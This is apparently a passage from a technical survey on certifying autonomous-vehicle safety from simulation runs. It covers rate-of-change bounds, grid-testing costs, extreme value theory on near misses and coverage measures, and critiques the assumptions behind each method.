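If the runs are independent, the distances support a stronger statement without further testing. If the smallest of 29,956 distances is 0.4 metres, the tester can have 95% confidence that at most 1 run in 10,000 comes closer than 0.4 metres. Conformal prediction, a related statistical method, uses past results to bound how often a new result will fall outside their range. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that such guarantees limit how often violations occur over a distribution of runs, but need not cover the worst case.

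To rule out failures everywhere on the map, the tester needs to know how quickly the distance can change from one scenario to another. Suppose it never changes faster than a known rate $L$:

$$|d(x) - d(x')| \leq L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

A run with distance $d(x)$ then rules out a failure in every scenario closer to $x$ than $d(x)/L$. For example, suppose each disturbance ranges from 0 to 1, the difference between two scenarios is the largest difference in any one disturbance, and $L$ is 10 metres per unit. A run with a distance of just over 1 metre rules out a failure in every scenario within 0.1 of it in each disturbance. Five evenly spaced values per disturbance are then enough to cover every scenario, if every run has a distance above 1 metre.

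| Disturbances | Runs needed | Time at 30 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 minutes |
| 6 | 15,625 | 5.4 days |
| 20 | about $10^{14}$ | about 90 million years |

The 600 values in the longer crosswalk scenario would take about $10^{419}$ runs. Smaller distances increase the number of runs needed, because the size of the region each run clears is proportional to the distance raised to the power of the number of disturbances. Halving the distance shrinks the cleared region to a quarter of its size with two disturbances, and to about a millionth with twenty. *ModelGuard* (2021) uses a similar formula to calculate how much of a space a single sample can exclude.

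### Why a driving stack may have no limit on the rate of change

A driving stack makes discrete decisions, so the distance to failure can change abruptly. In the earlier fog example, it drops from five metres to zero as soon as fog density reaches 60%, so no finite $L$ is large enough. The same can happen when a planner switches from yielding to passing first. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a similar limit for a simulated cart. Its coverage guarantee holds for models with a limited rate of change, but a model with a wall in the cart's path does not meet that condition.

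Even if a limit exists, a black-box tester may have no way to learn it. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) explains that methods for extending results from samples to a whole space usually require such a limit in advance, and that guarantees covering the whole space are generally infeasible without one.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that comparing many pairs of runs and taking the steepest change gives only a lower bound on the rate, while the argument needs an upper bound. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) suggests fitting a statistical distribution to the observed rates and estimating their maximum from it. Neither approach would work for the car that stops five metres short of every pedestrian except the few it fails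 to track. Until a test includes one of those few, every run gives the same distance, so the estimated rate is zero and a single safe run would appear to show that the entire map is safe.

Some methods assume a cleared region without measuring a rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competency test in which each passed case also clears similar cases. Harder cases clear smaller regions, and difficulty is based on how strongly the car would have to brake. The car's actual distance does not affect the region's size, so passing a case by ten centimetres clears as much as passing it by five metres.

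Liu and colleagues also assume that a cleared region contains no hidden failure, setting the probability of this to 1. Their formula then gives 100% confidence over the covered cases for any car that passes the tests, so the confidence comes from the assumption. A separate part of their assessment estimates the crash rate by importance sampling in simulated traffic, without relying on cleared regions.

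Part-X, a method by Pedrielli and colleagues, tries to handle abrupt changes by dividing the map and fitting a separate Gaussian process to each part. It then predicts the smallest and largest distances in each part. It labels a part safe if even a cautious prediction of the smallest distance is above zero, and unsafe if even a cautious prediction of the largest is below zero. It divides the remaining parts again and eventually estimates what share of the map fails. In the fog example, a division near 60% would leave a smooth function on each side.

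The guarantee assumes that the distance is smooth within each part, that the Gaussian process's settings are known, and that the model predicts held-out runs well. A model fitted to runs that all stopped at five metres would predict held-out runs perfectly and still miss the tracking fault. Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on mathematical functions and a simulated F-16, not on a driving stack.

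### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the failure probability from runs that came close to failing. It fits a curve to the rarest observations and extends it to values that nobody has observed. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes its advantage over older road-safety methods, which predicted accidents by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Extreme value theory instead uses an estimate based on how the near misses vary.

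One common version counts the runs with a distance below a threshold $u$ and fits a curve to how far below it they fall. The estimated failure probability is

$$P(d \leq 0) = P(d < u) \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the curve and $\xi$ its shape. When $\xi$ is zero, the last factor becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$. Suppose 100 of 10,000 independent runs come within 2 metres of the pedestrian, none fails, and the fitted scale is 0.4 metres. The estimate then depends heavily on the shape:

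| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 102,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5,800 |

With 100 near misses, a typical error in $\xi$ is about 0.1, so it is hard to tell the neighbouring rows apart using these runs. The zero-failure bound from the same 10,000 runs, 1 in 3,300, is less precise but does not depend on the shape of a curve.

The method also assumes that near misses and crashes belong to one continuous tail. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* states this as a requirement that the process be smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of methods for automated driving, calls the mathematical prerequisites the only significant threat to the method's validity and notes that they depend partly on the chosen measure.

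This premise can fail if a driving stack's crashes have a different cause from its near misses. Suppose a car's stopping gaps average five metres with a standard deviation of half a metre, but it loses track of one pedestrian in 100,000 and hits them. Ten thousand runs will most likely include only ordinary stops. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, a gap of zero would occur less than once in $10^{23}$ runs, so the estimate would miss almost all of the risk.

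Checking the method against real crashes is difficult because they are rare. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied it to sensor data from Waymo vehicles but had no crashes for comparison, so the researchers checked its predictions against near misses of different severity. The method predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. Overestimating severe near misses is safer than underestimating them, but the curve fitted worst towards the crash boundary, where accuracy mattered most.

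### Coverage measures

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the space of scenarios. Corso and colleagues suggest using them when failures are extremely rare or the tester has no traffic model. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tests. A smaller radius means that every possible scenario is closer to a tested one.

Because dispersion is hard to compute with many disturbances, the survey also gives an approximation. The tester lays a grid over the map and averages the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, capped at the grid spacing $\delta$:

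$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min(d_j, \delta)$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test, measured on the map, not in the simulated world. If a square map has a five-by-five grid with points along its edges, testing all 25 points gives 100% coverage. But neighboring points are a quarter of the map's width apart, so a square region of failures covering 4% of the map can fit between them.

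Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. For any box $B$ on the map, it compares the share of tests inside the box with the box's share of the total volume, and then takes the largest difference:

$$D^* = \max_B \left|\frac{\text{tests in } B}{\text{all tests}} - \frac{\text{volume of } B}{\text{total volume}}\right|$$

Corso and colleagues define star discrepancy over all subregions, but the standard definition uses only boxes that start at one corner of the map. If any subregion counted, one could consist of tiny patches around the tests, and every finite set of tests would score 1, the worst possible. Under the standard definition, 25 tests at the centres of a five-by-five grid of equal squares score 0.19, while 25 copies of one test in the middle of the map score 0.75.

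Neither measure uses the results of the runs, so a safe car and a dangerous one get the same coverage from the same tests. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) turns an evenly spaced set of samples into a proof, but only by combining it with a limit on the rate of change. Coverage also doesn't account for disturbances that the tester left out, so a search can fill the whole map of $\tau$ and $v$ without testing fog.

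For long scenarios, a tester with access to the simulator's state can measure coverage of the situations reached instead of the disturbances tried. Many situations may be impossible to reach, so this coverage may never approach 100%. To deal with this, Corso and colleagues describe stopping the tests when additional runs barely increase coverage. However, coverage growth can slow before the search has reached every situation it can, because the search keeps returning to the same ones.
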